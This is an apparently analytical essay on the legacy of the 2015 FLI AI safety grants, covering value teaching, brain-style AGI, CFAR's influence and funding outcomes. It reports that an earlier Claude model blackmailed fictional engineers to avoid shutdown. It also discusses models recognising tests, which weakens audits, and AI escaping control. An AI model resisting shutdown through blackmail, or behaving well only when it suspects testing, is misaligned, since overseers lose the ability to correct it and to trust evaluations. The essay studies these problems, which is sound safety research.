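Steunebrink's plan to teach an AI its values also has a modern counterpart. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic changed the training of its Claude models after an earlier version blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. The tests gave the model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They are much like Steunebrink's tests under pressure, because the model can reach its goal most easily by breaking a constraint.

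The researchers tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it then took the unethical option:

| Extra training | Amount of text, in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
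| More examples with reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The examples of advice were the least like the test, needed the least text, and produced better results on a broader safety assessment. Examples close to the test could be misleading, since Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

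The results support Steunebrink's view that teachers should aim for understanding and not only for correct behaviour. He and his colleagues had ranked explaining something above predicting it or achieving goals with it, and explanations turned out to be among the most useful things for Claude to practise. Training on reasons changed the model's behaviour in more situations than training on actions alone, though the experiment cannot show that the model understood the explanations as a person would.

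Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and on stories about AIs that behave well. Together, the documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Models that knew the constitution better also tended to behave better, but a later stage of reinforcement learning improved their recall of it without improving their answers to open questions about values. Steunebrink had warned about this gap between understanding a constraint and respecting it.

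His hope that values would settle early also has some support. When the researchers put smaller models through further reinforcement learning, those first trained on the constitution kept their advantage. But the later training also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was an easier test than training the models towards a goal that conflicts with their values.

There are signs that the values had not spread through everything the model knew, as Steunebrink hoped. Claude misbehaved more when the test scenario gave the AI another name. Models trained on the constitution also answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe. Kutasov and colleagues concluded from this difference that the model had not fully taken on the Claude character, and they found the same difference in the later Claude Opus 4.5. The good behaviour seems to belong partly to a character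 that the model has learned to play. The researchers also could not rule out situations in which Claude would act harmfully without their tests detecting it.

The teachers also differ. In his January 2017 slides, Steunebrink wanted to distinguish the people who build an AI from those who teach it, so that each group would be responsible for its own part. Anthropic does both jobs, and it gives some of the teaching to Claude. In the advice training, Claude drafted the dilemmas, answered them and then rewrote its answers to fit the constitution more closely. Leaving out the rewriting raised the rate of misbehaviour to 19%. An AI that helps write its own lessons can produce far more of them than people could, but it may also pass on its own misunderstandings.

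### Tests that the model recognises

Steunebrink's pressure tests work only if the agent has to give something up to respect a constraint. If the agent thinks the situation is invented, it has nothing to lose by respecting the constraint.

An example shows how much this could matter. Suppose half of all agents hold a certain value, and those agents pass a test of it 95% of the time, whether or not they suspect they are being tested. Agents without the value pass 20% of the time when they believe the situation is real and 90% of the time when they suspect a test. A pass then raises the chance that an agent holds the value from 50% to 83% (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.20)) if the agent believes the situation is real, but only to 51% (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90)) if it suspects a test.

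A model that suspects a test and passes it may have behaved well for reasons other than suspicion. To find out whether suspicion was the cause, testers would have to compare the model's behaviour with and without it, but a model that suspects nearly every test gives them few cases without it.

Steunebrink planned to finish the testing before an agent became capable of deceiving its testers. That schedule hardly works for a language model, which may already have read about the tests. Kutasov and colleagues therefore ran most of their experiments on models trained on text collected before Anthropic published its blackmail scenarios. Anthropic has also made the test situations in Petri, its automated auditing tool, more realistic, so that models are less likely to recognise them as tests. This helps only until models learn to recognise the new situations, so developers have to keep changing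 the tests.

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a 2026 report by the UK government's AI Security Institute, draws on 25 interviews with experts. It divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Steunebrink's test theory was mainly about auditing. Test awareness makes monitoring and investigation more important, because a model in use has real tasks and less reason to treat them as tests.

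### The brain-style machine that may still come

The main person to continue Herd's line of inquiry is Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who became interested in AGI safety around 2018 or 2019. Byrnes asks how people could make an AGI safe if engineers worked out how the brain learns and built a machine on the same principles. He set out his answer in a series of 15 posts, which he has continued to revise.

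Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. In his view, the learning part makes up most of the brain, including the cortex, and acquires almost all its knowledge during life. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is much smaller and supplies the innate drives. Engineers could therefore copy the brain's way of learning long before anyone understood a particular adult brain, just as a programmer can train a network to recognise cats without knowing how the trained network recognises them.

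He has concluded that the features most relevant to safety would resemble a known type of reinforcement learning. One part of the system would propose thoughts and plans using a model of the world. Another would predict how each would turn out, with separate predictions for things like pain, food and social approval. The steering part would use these predictions to judge which thoughts to favour. This is a more detailed version of the system in Herd's account, where motivation also selects lines of thought.

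The hard part is making such a system care about people. A person's genes cannot specify which pattern in the cortex will represent a friend, because that pattern forms only after the two have met. Byrnes has sketched a possible solution. Innate circuits can detect faces and voices, and the brain can learn to predict when these detectors will fire, until merely thinking about a friend produces the same signal. If the thought also brings up a faint version of the friend's distress, circuits that receive both signals could make relieving the distress rewarding.

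Jilk, Herd and their co-authors had proposed giving a machine social drives, but did not explain in as much detail as Byrnes how the drives might work. Byrnes's sketch is still a hypothesis about the brain, and nobody has turned it into a reward system and shown that it produces kindness. He describes the central problem as open. Byrnes said on a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, which had funded Herd, that the main need was "motivation control", so that an AGI does not turn out like a callous sociopath.

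Byrnes thinks brain-style AGI may still arrive because, in his view, language models lack some of the brain's most important abilities. One is the ability to form a single thought that combines an immediate action with short-term predictions and a flexible long-term plan. He thinks enthusiasts notice how well language models do on difficult exams and overlook what they still cannot do. He also thinks a brain-style AGI would go far beyond the best human scientists and engineers.

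One reader replied that a language-model agent that writes out its reasoning and plans may already have the ability Byrnes described. The objection has some force, since language models have continued to gain abilities without becoming much more like brains. But such an agent could get the same results by a different method, and a cheaper or more capable brain-style design could still replace it. Herd could therefore still be right, whereas Steunebrink's plan for an ignorant young machine does not fit the systems that now lead the field. If brain-style AGI arrives, early work on its motives will have been worth doing, even if it was of no use for language models.

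### Whether the ideas travelled

Later researchers may share an idea with an earlier project because they learned it from the project, because both learned it from an older source, or because the problem has an obvious solution. A citation where the idea appears is good evidence that they learned it from the project, and so is a researcher's own account of where the idea came from. Reused code or a distinctive detail would also be strong evidence, but a general resemblance is much weaker. For example, a later system might score its rules with AERA's formula and the same two thresholds, or a later test might use Steunebrink's five components.

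The references in the closest later work are a better guide to whether anyone used the project's work than a total citation count, which treats a passing mention and a borrowed method equally. Zhang and colleagues cite Schmidhuber repeatedly, including his 2007 chapter on the Gödel machine, but nothing by Steunebrink, Nivel or Thórisson. They attribute the idea of trying changes and keeping the useful ones to biological evolution and to earlier research on open-ended search, and they use none of EXPAI's special vocabulary. They most likely arrived at the idea independently, starting from the Gödel machine as Steunebrink had.

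The 2026 survey by Ren and colleagues is even stronger evidence, because Schmidhuber co-wrote both it and the 2016 paper on EXPAI. The survey's history of self-improving machines includes the 2013 report on AERA and a 2012 chapter by Steunebrink and Schmidhuber on how to build a Gödel machine, but leaves out the EXPAI paper. This omission suggests that Schmidhuber and his co-authors did not consider the paper an essential step.

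When other recent histories credit Steunebrink, it is likewise for research he finished before the grant. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* credits the 2012 chapter alongside Schmidhuber's original proposal. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces recursive self-improvement from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 description of an intelligence explosion, through Yudkowsky's idea of a "seed AI", to the Gödel machine.

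That earlier research may have had a more direct influence through Wenyi Wang. Wang's *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (2018) cited both the AERA report and the 2012 chapter. Wang later worked with Schmidhuber and was first author of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, according to the reference list of *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026). So at least one designer of the new agents had known about AERA for years. Confirming the influence would require a statement from Wang or a specific feature taken from AERA.

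Some of the resemblance probably comes from a shared source. In the 1990s Schmidhuber developed the success-story algorithm, which lets a learning system modify itself and later undo changes that have not helped enough. The system keeps a change only if its average reward since that change is higher than its average since the previous surviving change. Suppose a machine has averaged 1 point an hour over 100 hours. It has averaged 1.4 points an hour since making change A at hour 50, and 1.2 since making change B at hour 80. The algorithm keeps A but undoes B, because B's rate is lower than A's, even though it is above the lifetime average.

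Rating changes over time and being able to revert them are two of EXPAI's five properties, and this algorithm already had both. Nivel and colleagues wrote in 2013 that AERA was closer in spirit to other work by Schmidhuber than to the Gödel machine. Modern self-improving agents could therefore share features with EXPAI without taking anything from it.

The evidence of influence is even weaker for the teaching of values. Kutasov and colleagues refer to Anthropic's earlier experiments and other recent research on language models, but do not mention EXPAI. The one personal connection is that their co-author Jan Leike spoke in the same 2016 Berkeley series where Steunebrink presented his ideas about values. This is poor evidence that an idea passed between them, especially as Kutasov and colleagues report finding by trial and error that explanations worked better than examples.

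The 2017 paper on anthropomorphic reasoning had a clearer influence on later work. Byrnes discusses its proposal directly when he considers giving an AGI human social instincts, and he treats it as an earlier version of one of his two main approaches. He may not have taken the question itself from the paper, though. His interest in reward and learning could have come straight from neuroscience, where Randall O'Reilly, one of the paper's four co-authors, was already well known. Byrnes has named O'Reilly as someone who would probably accept most of his view that the cortex learns from scratch.

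### Where AERA went

The clearest continuation of Steunebrink's work came from his own collaborators. Thórisson's group in Reykjavik kept developing AERA and released a public version, OpenAERA. *Seed-Programmed Autonomous General Learning* (Thórisson, 2020) presents a theory of machines that begin with a small seed and build up knowledge of cause and effect piece by piece. The paper appeared at a workshop on self-supervised learning, four years after the EXPAI papers.

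Steunebrink and Nivel returned to the subject in *The Road to General Intelligence* (2022), written with Jerry Swan and three other colleagues. They argued that machine learning, as most researchers practise it, is fundamentally at odds with any reasonable notion of intelligence, and proposed an architecture that can reason about its situation, combine knowledge in new ways and act sensibly whenever time runs out. They called this last ability "anytime bounded rationality", also the title of a 2015 paper on AERA by Nivel, Thórisson, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber.

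The ideas certainly carried over into later work, because the same people continued it. But most of what they kept was the architecture, which they had developed before FLI's grant. The grant's own contribution was a plan for teaching and testing a growing machine, which required a machine capable enough to be worth teaching. The book came out in the year that ChatGPT made language models familiar to the public, and since then developers have taught and tested the kind of system the book rejects.

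## Whether the lasting effect came through people

The grants could have mattered by bringing people into AI safety or keeping them there, even if almost nobody used the papers. Someone who joins a young field may work in it for decades, while research results can go out of date within a few years. Open Philanthropy had hoped that the 2015 round would attract people from different backgrounds.

Counting the grant winners who still work on safety would overstate the effect, because some of them would have done so without the money. A fairer estimate must account for what each person was doing before the grant and what else could explain their later choices.

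### Herd's return to alignment

Seth Herd now works on alignment full time, but he switched several years after his grant ended. Herd writes in his online profile that he researched computer models of the brain from the time he got his PhD in 2006 until the end of 2022. He is now a research fellow at the Astera Institute, a nonprofit that supports scientific research.

Herd uses his knowledge of the brain to predict how language models will develop. He compares a current model to a person who cannot remember past experiences and has very little ability to plan or exercise self-control. An office assistant built on a language model might order lunch from the same unreliable caterer every month. If it could remember the earlier lunches and check its plan against them, it would choose another caterer, even if the underlying model had not improved. Herd thinks that adding memory and planning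 would turn language models into cognitive architectures with the full range of human mental abilities, and that these could soon outsmart people.

Memory also makes alignment harder, because an agent that keeps learning after its release may not keep the goals its developers tested. Herd wrote a post on this problem in April 2025 and a series of five on continual learning in June 2026. FLI had paid him to study much the same problem, and his theory of drift will become more relevant if developers release language models that keep learning.

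Herd expects developers to build AGI that follows instructions. If they do, they will not need a definition of ethics that a machine could never misread, and they can order the machine to help find faults in its own alignment. He acknowledges that this would not help once the machine had escaped their control, and that selfish people could use an obedient machine to seize power. He puts humanity's chance of long-term survival at around 50%.

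He would probably have come back to the subject without the 2015 grant. He had worried since about 2004 that his field's research could help people build AGI, and he grew reluctant to publish his full theories in case they sped up AI progress. *My research agenda and work* also dates his thinking about brain-like AGI and its alignment to 2004. His profile traces his current approach to when language models suddenly began to look intelligent, and does not mention the grant.

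The $98,400 grant may still have influenced what he worked on when he returned. His 2023 post, *The alignment stability problem*, took up the problem that he and his co-authors had set out in their 2019 chapter. The grant therefore probably gave him a head start on that one problem, though he could have reached it on his own through his research on how the brain learns.

### Steunebrink and NNAISENSE

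In 2016, when Kumar profiled him, Bas Steunebrink was a postdoctoral researcher at IDSIA and a co-founder of NNAISENSE, a company that had grown out of the laboratory. According to the Swiss start-up directory startup.ch, the company dates from September 2014, ten months before FLI announced its grants.

NNAISENSE built large neural networks to inspect, model and control industrial processes such as making steel and glass. It worked with Audi on automated parking and with the automation company Festo on a robotic hand, and in 2017 it won the Learning to Run reinforcement-learning competition. A German technology group invested in the company in 2018. In 2022 NNAISENSE released a software library for evolutionary algorithms, which improve a set of candidate solutions by repeatedly varying them and keeping the best. In November 2025 startup.ch listed the news that a German asset manager had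 bought the company. FounderNest's database entry, *NNAISENSE*, names the buyer as ACATIS and dates the purchase to October.

This work was very different from EXPAI. Steunebrink had valued AERA's readable granules, but his company sold neural networks. These positions are compatible because a network that helps run a glass furnace has a narrow job and engineers can check its output. However, the company's success did not show that anyone could raise a safe general intelligence.

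The grant seems to have paid for a period in which he concentrated on how to teach and test self-improving machines. It cannot have led him into industry, because the company came first, and it did not introduce him to such machines, since he had co-written the report on AERA in 2013. Continuing that work would have been demanding because, as Kumar noted, EXPAI required extensive in-person work with the machine, whereas other researchers could develop a learning algorithm at a computer.

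It is unclear whether Steunebrink published on safety after his January 2017 talk. His 2022 book, *The Road to General Intelligence*, is mainly about design. It is also unclear how long he stayed with NNAISENSE.

### What CFAR's former participants reported

Anna Salamon had worked at MIRI since 2008, so the grant did not draw her into AI safety either. Its effect on people would have to come through the students she taught.

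Herd's later work supports her view that researchers needed help. From 2011 to 2014 he studied how biases arise in the brain, as part of a programme for the American intelligence agencies. In a May 2026 essay on AI risk, he argues that confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, is still strong in alignment research. He thinks it is stronger where direct evidence is scarcer, and that it builds up over several stages of thinking. For example, if bias multiplied the apparent odds of a favoured theory by 1.3 each time a researcher chose, judged and remembered what to read, the odds would more than double (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2), although an experiment on any one stage would find only a modest effect. Herd also notes that people in the field already know more than most about bias, which raises the same doubt about training as Kahneman's planning error.

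CFAR had 894 former participants by June 2017. In its impact report, CFAR counted 159 of them as having moved to a higher-impact path partly because of its influence. It classed only 28 of the 159 as preparing for a technical career in AI safety, and these people did not yet have a job or a record of work in the field. Another 15 had worked at or with MIRI, and 32 counted mainly because of their donations. About half of the former participants did not answer the survey behind this count, so CFAR may have missed some successes.

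CFAR's staff then sought interviews with 29 of the people they thought had the highest impact. They asked each person what "counterfactual you" would be doing without CFAR, partly because a polite person could answer that question without giving CFAR any credit. They completed 22 profiles, including 12 of people chosen for their work on AI safety. All 12 knew about the subject before they came to CFAR, and for eight it was already a major focus. CFAR therefore seems mostly to have helped people who were already interested.

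Several MIRI researchers estimated the size of that help for the case studies that CFAR published in January 2017:

| Researcher | CFAR programme | Researcher's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Patrick LaVictoire | A workshop in 2012 | CFAR's existence raised his chance of working at MIRI from about 30% to about 60% |
| Jessica Taylor | A workshop in January 2015 | She would have joined MIRI later, with a 10–50% chance of never joining |
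| Scott Garrabrant | The MIRI Summer Fellows programme in 2015 | He would most likely have joined half a year later, but might have taken a university post |

LaVictoire estimated that CFAR deserved credit for 30 percentage points, or about a third of one researcher, but he did not expect to be good at judging such questions.

One person's decision can also affect other people's. Benja Fallenstein had been reluctant to leave her doctoral programme for MIRI. After a CFAR workshop in July 2013, she used goal factoring to work out what bothered her about leaving, realised she could fix it, and took the job. Nate Soares said that MIRI brought him in because Fallenstein had asked after him, and that he would otherwise have got involved at least a couple of years later. He was running MIRI by May 2015. Giving CFAR full credit for both of them would count part of the same effect twice.

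All these people attended CFAR programmes before FLI paid out its grants, so their cases illustrate what such training might do but are not evidence of the effect of Salamon's grant. CFAR found that four of the nine technical researchers it profiled had benefited most from one of its AI-focused programmes. It did not say whether any of the four had attended the machine-learning workshop of September 2016.

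By CFAR's figures, 28 of 894 participants started preparing for a technical career in AI safety. At that rate, such a workshop with 45 participants would produce roughly one or two people who did so. The multiple of 3.3 that CFAR estimated for its AI programmes would raise the number to four or five, if it applied to career changes. Some of these people would have chosen that career anyway.

### What the 2020 survey found

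Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed a wider group about their influences. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that it mainly invited people whom its staff and advisers expected to do especially valuable work for the long-term future. Of the 242 people invited, 217 answered. Rose (2021) reports in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* that some respondents worked on AI, while others worked on government policy, setting priorities or building up effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Many were young and had not settled on a career.

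One question let respondents name anything that had greatly increased the good they expected to do, including a parent or a natural wish to help. Fewer than 16 named CFAR, but it still ranked fourth among the specific people, organisations, writings and groups mentioned. Across several measures, Rose placed CFAR in a second tier with OpenAI and LessWrong. The first tier included the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the Future of Humanity Institute and the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. Respondents expressed negative views more often about organisations and writings associated with the rationality movement than about the others.

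SPARC, the summer programme for gifted school students, is in neither tier. Rose published only some of the scores, so SPARC may have scored poorly or the survey may not have asked about it. The survey does give some indirect support for teaching people that young. On average, respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at 20, but thought 16 would have been the best age for them. However, anyone such a programme had put off at 16 would not have been in the sample.

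SPARC soon received more money from other sources than from FLI. In 2018 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $560,000 over two years, partly because it hoped students would learn about effective altruism. Open Philanthropy's *SPARC — General Support* (2024) records a final grant of $180,000 in August 2024. The programme lasted long after FLI's grant, but this does not show how many students went into AI safety.

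Rose thought that most of the influences people reported in the survey dated from 2015 to 2018. That period is consistent with the timing of the 2015 round and includes the machine-learning workshop, but the published results do not separate that workshop from CFAR's other programmes.

People's accounts of what influenced them may also be unreliable, especially when a funder asks people it already knows. Open Philanthropy could see who had written each answer, and some respondents may have hoped for its money. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when respondents were shown a list of possible influences, but 13th or 15th when they answered freely. Leaders of some of the organisations on the list, including CFAR, had advised on the survey's design.

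The choice of respondents matters even if everyone answered honestly. If a workshop helped ten people into AI safety and persuaded 30 others that the field was not for them, a survey of people doing well in the field could reach the ten but would miss the 30. Rose recognised this and described the results as mainly "data about success stories".

### CFAR and the founding of FLI

CFAR may have had its largest effect on AI safety before it received FLI's grant, by helping FLI get started. Four of FLI's five founders had attended CFAR programmes. Max Tegmark, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn went to a workshop in March 2013, a year before they helped start FLI. Victoria Krakovna had attended an early version in 2011. Tegmark told CFAR that CFAR was "instrumental in the birth of the Future of Life Institute".

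According to CFAR's case studies, the workshops helped mainly by bringing people together. Several members of Boston's rationality community attended them, and in 2013 some of the group moved into a shared house called Citadel. Krakovna lived there and met Tegmark and Tallinn when they visited that autumn. The house then became a base for the volunteers who helped launch FLI and organise the Puerto Rico conference. In the comments on *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety*, one reader gave these volunteers and FLI's CFAR-trained leaders much of the credit for Musk's $10 million.

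Krakovna guessed that without the rationality community, FLI would probably not have taken the form it did, and the January 2015 conference might not have happened. She also thought some of the founders would have started another project to reduce existential risk. That seems likely, since Tegmark, Tallinn and the fifth founder, Anthony Aguirre, had already worked together on a conference in 2011.

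If Krakovna is right, CFAR helped make the whole 2015 round possible, and its influence on the field was far larger than a single workshop for 45 students was likely to have. But that influence would have come from CFAR's earlier work, and more through new friendships and volunteers than through any demonstrated improvement in reasoning.

It also means that FLI funded an organisation that had trained most of FLI's founders. The grants for Salamon's project and for SPARC, which CFAR helped to run, together made up about 3% of the round. The outside reviewers and the panel would have limited any favouritism, but it is unclear whether the founders who had attended CFAR workshops had a say in either decision.

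## What the funders concluded and what three small grants can show

Open Philanthropy, the round's second funder, reviewed the results in April 2017, about a year and a half into the projects. The review was not independent of FLI, since Daniel Dewey, whose opinions make up much of Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), had helped FLI run the competition before he joined Open Philanthropy, and FLI's staff read the text before publication. Open Philanthropy still acknowledged its doubts, writing that success was hard to assess because it had mainly wanted the grant to help a young field grow.

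### How Open Philanthropy judged the projects

The review sorts most of the 37 projects into groups:

| Group | Projects | Open Philanthropy's view |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the field | 4 | Particularly likely to help AI safety grow |
| Other promising projects | 9 | Good enough that it might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened without the round |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Some would probably have happened anyway, and it would probably not have funded them itself |
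| People and organisations in effective altruism | 8 | Somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway |
| CFAR and SPARC | 2 | Likely to be valuable |

If the groups do not overlap, they cover 29 projects and leave eight without comment. Dewey had low confidence in his ratings because nobody at Open Philanthropy had evaluated the projects in depth. Open Philanthropy also avoided naming most of them because it did not want to harm anyone's reputation based on rough impressions, so outsiders cannot tell how it rated Steunebrink's project or Herd's.

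Open Philanthropy did name CFAR. It had since made separate grants to CFAR and SPARC, and it expected FLI's two grants to be valuable for similar reasons. Its favourable view was based on the organisations rather than the workshop that Salamon had promised, and it came only seven months after the machine-learning workshop of September 2016.

For the round as a whole, Open Philanthropy repeated FLI's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops. But the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) explains that the 87 workshops include those that grant winners only took part in, and that the grants funded 15. Its list of papers includes a technical report and a working paper, which were not peer-reviewed. About half of the 37 winners have at least one paper on the list.

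Steunebrink has three papers on the list, as many as Stuart Russell, and Herd has none. Steunebrink received about 3% of the recommended money and produced about 7% of the listed papers, so his project did better than average by this measure. A count made this early shows that people were working, but not whether anyone needed the results.

Open Philanthropy thought the round had also had effects outside the projects, encouraging AI researchers in neighbouring fields to consider safety work and making the subject seem more legitimate. Jacob Steinhardt's workshop at a major machine-learning conference in 2016, which the grants supported, appeared to have helped the field. Russell had persuaded the National Science Foundation (NSF) to put language like FLI's into one of its calls for proposals, but the NSF official had approached him partly because of FLI's open letter, which came before the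 grants. Open Philanthropy suspected that a military programme on explainable AI was also related to the round, but had no specific evidence.

Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 had probably added little to these wider effects, because the round would have gone ahead without it. The effect on particular projects was easier to see. Dario Amodei had argued for 11 proposals that Open Philanthropy thought would otherwise have failed in the first stage. Ten of them advanced and four won grants. About eight winners had been below the cutoff before Open Philanthropy contributed. After a year, six of these appeared to have gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. These ratings came from the projects' own first-year reports, but they don't suggest that the last projects to qualify were a waste of money.

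Open Philanthropy had become more worried about relabelling, in which researchers describe their existing work as safety research without changing it. For example, an image recognition group could add a page about AI safety to its proposal and then run the experiments it had already planned. Its papers would count as results of the grant, even though the grant had only changed who paid for the work.

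A grant did more than relabel earlier work if it changed the questions the researcher asked. Steunebrink's project seems to meet that standard. AERA existed before the grant, but the plan for testing whether a growing machine would keep to its constraints was new. Herd also used the money to ask a safety question that his published research on the brain had not addressed.

### Explanations for a weak legacy

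Later researchers have rarely cited the three projects, and the grants seem to have had only modest effects on the careers of the people involved. Several explanations fit these facts, and they have different implications for funders.

One explanation is that the projects were designed for the wrong kind of AI. This fits Steunebrink best, since his method needed a machine that began with almost no knowledge. It fits Herd in part, because language models learn from reward but lack lasting drives. It does not fit Salamon, because better reasoning would have been useful whatever kind of AI people built.

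The risk of choosing the wrong architecture was already known in 2015. Another winner, Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford, received $119,670 to model how funders should divide their money between safety work for different time horizons and different kinds of AI. He wrote in his project summary, reproduced in Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, that he did not expect superintelligent systems to use the architectures of the day.

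Such a model might have to compare a project worth 100 points if developers adopt the architecture it studies, and nothing otherwise, with a more general project worth 10 points in either case. If the architecture has a 5% chance of adoption, the specialised project has an expected value of 5 points, so the general one is better. At 15%, the specialised project's expected value rises to 15 points, making it the better choice. Nobody in 2015 could have told a 5% chance from a 15% chance with any confidence, so AI's having developed differently does not prove that the original grants were foolish.

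Lack of money is a more ordinary explanation. Herd's $33,000 a year would not have paid for one full-time researcher. With two or three times as much, he might have hired a programmer to build a simple model instead of waiting for someone else's. Steunebrink had twice as much as Herd and still did not produce the method he had promised, but developing a way to teach and test an entire artificial mind could easily cost several million dollars.

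The projects also lacked follow-on funding. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams asked for $47 million in the second round and FLI awarded $2 million, half the amount it had held back in 2015. The awards covered about 4% of the amount requested, compared with about 7% in 2015. The second round was specifically about AGI safety, which was Steunebrink's and Herd's subject. Its ten winners included Stefano Ermon and Owain Evans, who had also won grants in 2015, but not Steunebrink, Herd or Salamon. It is unclear whether any of the three applied.

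In early 2025 Coefficient Giving expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research in five months, almost six times the whole 2015 round. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has gathered £27 million for alignment research and announced its first 60 grants. By then Steunebrink's project was almost ten years old, and a new applicant would have had to explain what that work offered people working on language models.

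Salamon's case is different because more funding followed, and CFAR ran many more such workshops. Her project left little evidence of success mainly because CFAR never found a good way to measure whether its students reasoned better.

Shared tools might have helped the two technical projects as much as money. A student with a new idea in deep learning can download a standard program and test problems. In 2016 a student who wanted to test EXPAI had to learn AERA, preferably by working with the few people who understood it. Herd had no working model to share yet.

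Finally, the researchers were somewhat isolated. Steunebrink published his three papers at a conference on AGI, using terms such as "granule" and "drive" that had no exact equivalent in mainstream machine learning. Herd and his colleagues published a journal article and a book chapter on a type of AGI that few engineers were trying to build. But their isolation is hard to separate from their choice of architecture. People who wanted to design whole minds went to the AGI conferences because most machine-learning researchers had given up on doing so. Even with better connections, Steunebrink would still have had to persuade those researchers to try again.

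### Two grants with clearer results

Paul Christiano was a graduate student at Berkeley when FLI recommended $50,000 for his project, about half of Herd's grant and a quarter of Steunebrink's. *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) describes a compromise between having a person approve every decision and letting a machine pursue a goal unsupervised. The machine would do what its operator would have told it to do if asked. For example, an office assistant might have its manager check one email in a hundred and learn to predict her verdict on the other 99. The machine could predict wrongly, and some decisions would be too complicated for the manager to judge, so Christiano also studied how people could use AI systems to help them evaluate more advanced ones (Future of Life Institute, *Supervising AI Growth*). FLI's list for 2016 includes no paper by him. But he finished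 his doctorate in 2017, joined OpenAI and eventually ran its language model alignment team, according to Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast. Christiano's *Publications* page lists several papers from 2019 to 2021 on training language models with human feedback, a method that became a standard step in making chatbots. In one of them, a model summarised whole books in stages, so that people could judge its work without reading the entire book.

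Russell's grant was much larger, at $342,727. Kumar (2016) explains in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* that Russell's team described alignment as a game between a person who wants something and a robot that tries to provide it but doesn't know at first what it is. The robot learns by watching, so if its owner makes coffee every morning, it infers that she likes coffee. The same uncertainty can make a robot accept being switched off. Suppose it thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it acts immediately, the expected value is 2 points (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). If it announces the plan first and she can switch it off when the plan is bad, the expected value rises to 6 (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0). A robot that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by giving her the choice. Russell also taught a course to about 20 doctoral students,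 and the group kept meeting weekly afterwards. In the summer of 2016 Open Philanthropy gave him more than $5.5 million for a new centre at Berkeley, about 16 times FLI's grant.

| Investigator | FLI grant | Papers on FLI's 2016 list | Did the work need a particular kind of AI? | Later support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | $50,000 | 0 | No | A post at OpenAI |
| Herd | $98,400 | 0 | Yes, brain-style motivation | None known for the project |
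| Salamon | $111,757 | 0 | No | Open Philanthropy's grants to CFAR |
| Steunebrink | $196,650 | 3 | Yes, a machine that grows from a small seed | None known for the teaching plan |
| Russell | $342,727 | 3 | No | More than $5.5 million for a research centre |

Christiano's grant shows that a small sum did not necessarily make a project fail. But he could work out his proposal on paper, while Herd needed a working simulation. The same money pays for much more theoretical work than software development, so Herd's budget may still explain why half of his project never appeared.

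The number of early papers was a poor guide to later influence. By the end of 2016, Russell and Steunebrink had three each and Christiano had none, but Christiano's later work probably had the most influence on how companies train AI.

The clearest difference is that Christiano and Russell asked how a machine could learn what people want, which matters for almost any machine that learns. Christiano could continue this work on language models when they became important. Both men gained colleagues and far more money within about two years. Steunebrink and Herd had neither advantage. The comparison supports two explanations, the wrong architecture and the lack of follow-on support. It cannot separate them, because funders and employers are more likely to support research that fits the systems people are already building.

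FLI also can't take all the credit for the successes. Russell was already a famous computer scientist and had helped organise the Puerto Rico conference. Christiano had been writing about how to control AI before he won the grant, and OpenAI supplied the models and most of the collaborators for his experiments. Either man might have achieved as much without FLI. Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center and served as technical lead of the US government's AI safety institute, and a $50,000 grant can explain only a small part of that career.

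Comparing the three projects with these two is also biased, because Christiano and Russell are obvious choices only now that people know how their work turned out. Suppose that 30 of the 37 projects had used ordinary machine learning and that two of those 30 had become influential, a success rate of about 7%. At that rate, three unusual projects would produce 0.2 successes on average, so it would be no surprise if none succeeded. But someone who looked only at the two winners would conclude that ordinary machine learning was the way to succeed. For a fair test, researchers would have to sort all 37 proposals by features that reviewers could see in 2015, and only then look up the results.

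### How much can three failures prove?

Chance alone could explain why none of the three projects had a large influence. Suppose someone drew three of the 37 projects at random. The probability of missing all four that Dewey thought best for the field would be:

33/37 × 32/36 × 31/35 ≈ 0.70

So about 70% of such draws would include none of the best four projects, and 26% would include none of the 13 in the top two groups. A typical set of three would probably include something promising but nothing outstanding.

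Another approach is to assume that every grant has the same chance of a large influence and ask how often three in a row would fail:

| Chance that one grant has a large influence | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|
| 5% | 86% |
| 10% | 73% |
| 30% | 34% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 63% | 5% |

Scientists often reject a hypothesis if it would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time. By that rule, three failures rule out only success rates above about 63%, which is higher than a sensible funder would expect from speculative research. To reject a rate of 10%, a funder would need 29 failures in a row, more than three-quarters of the grants in the 2015 round.

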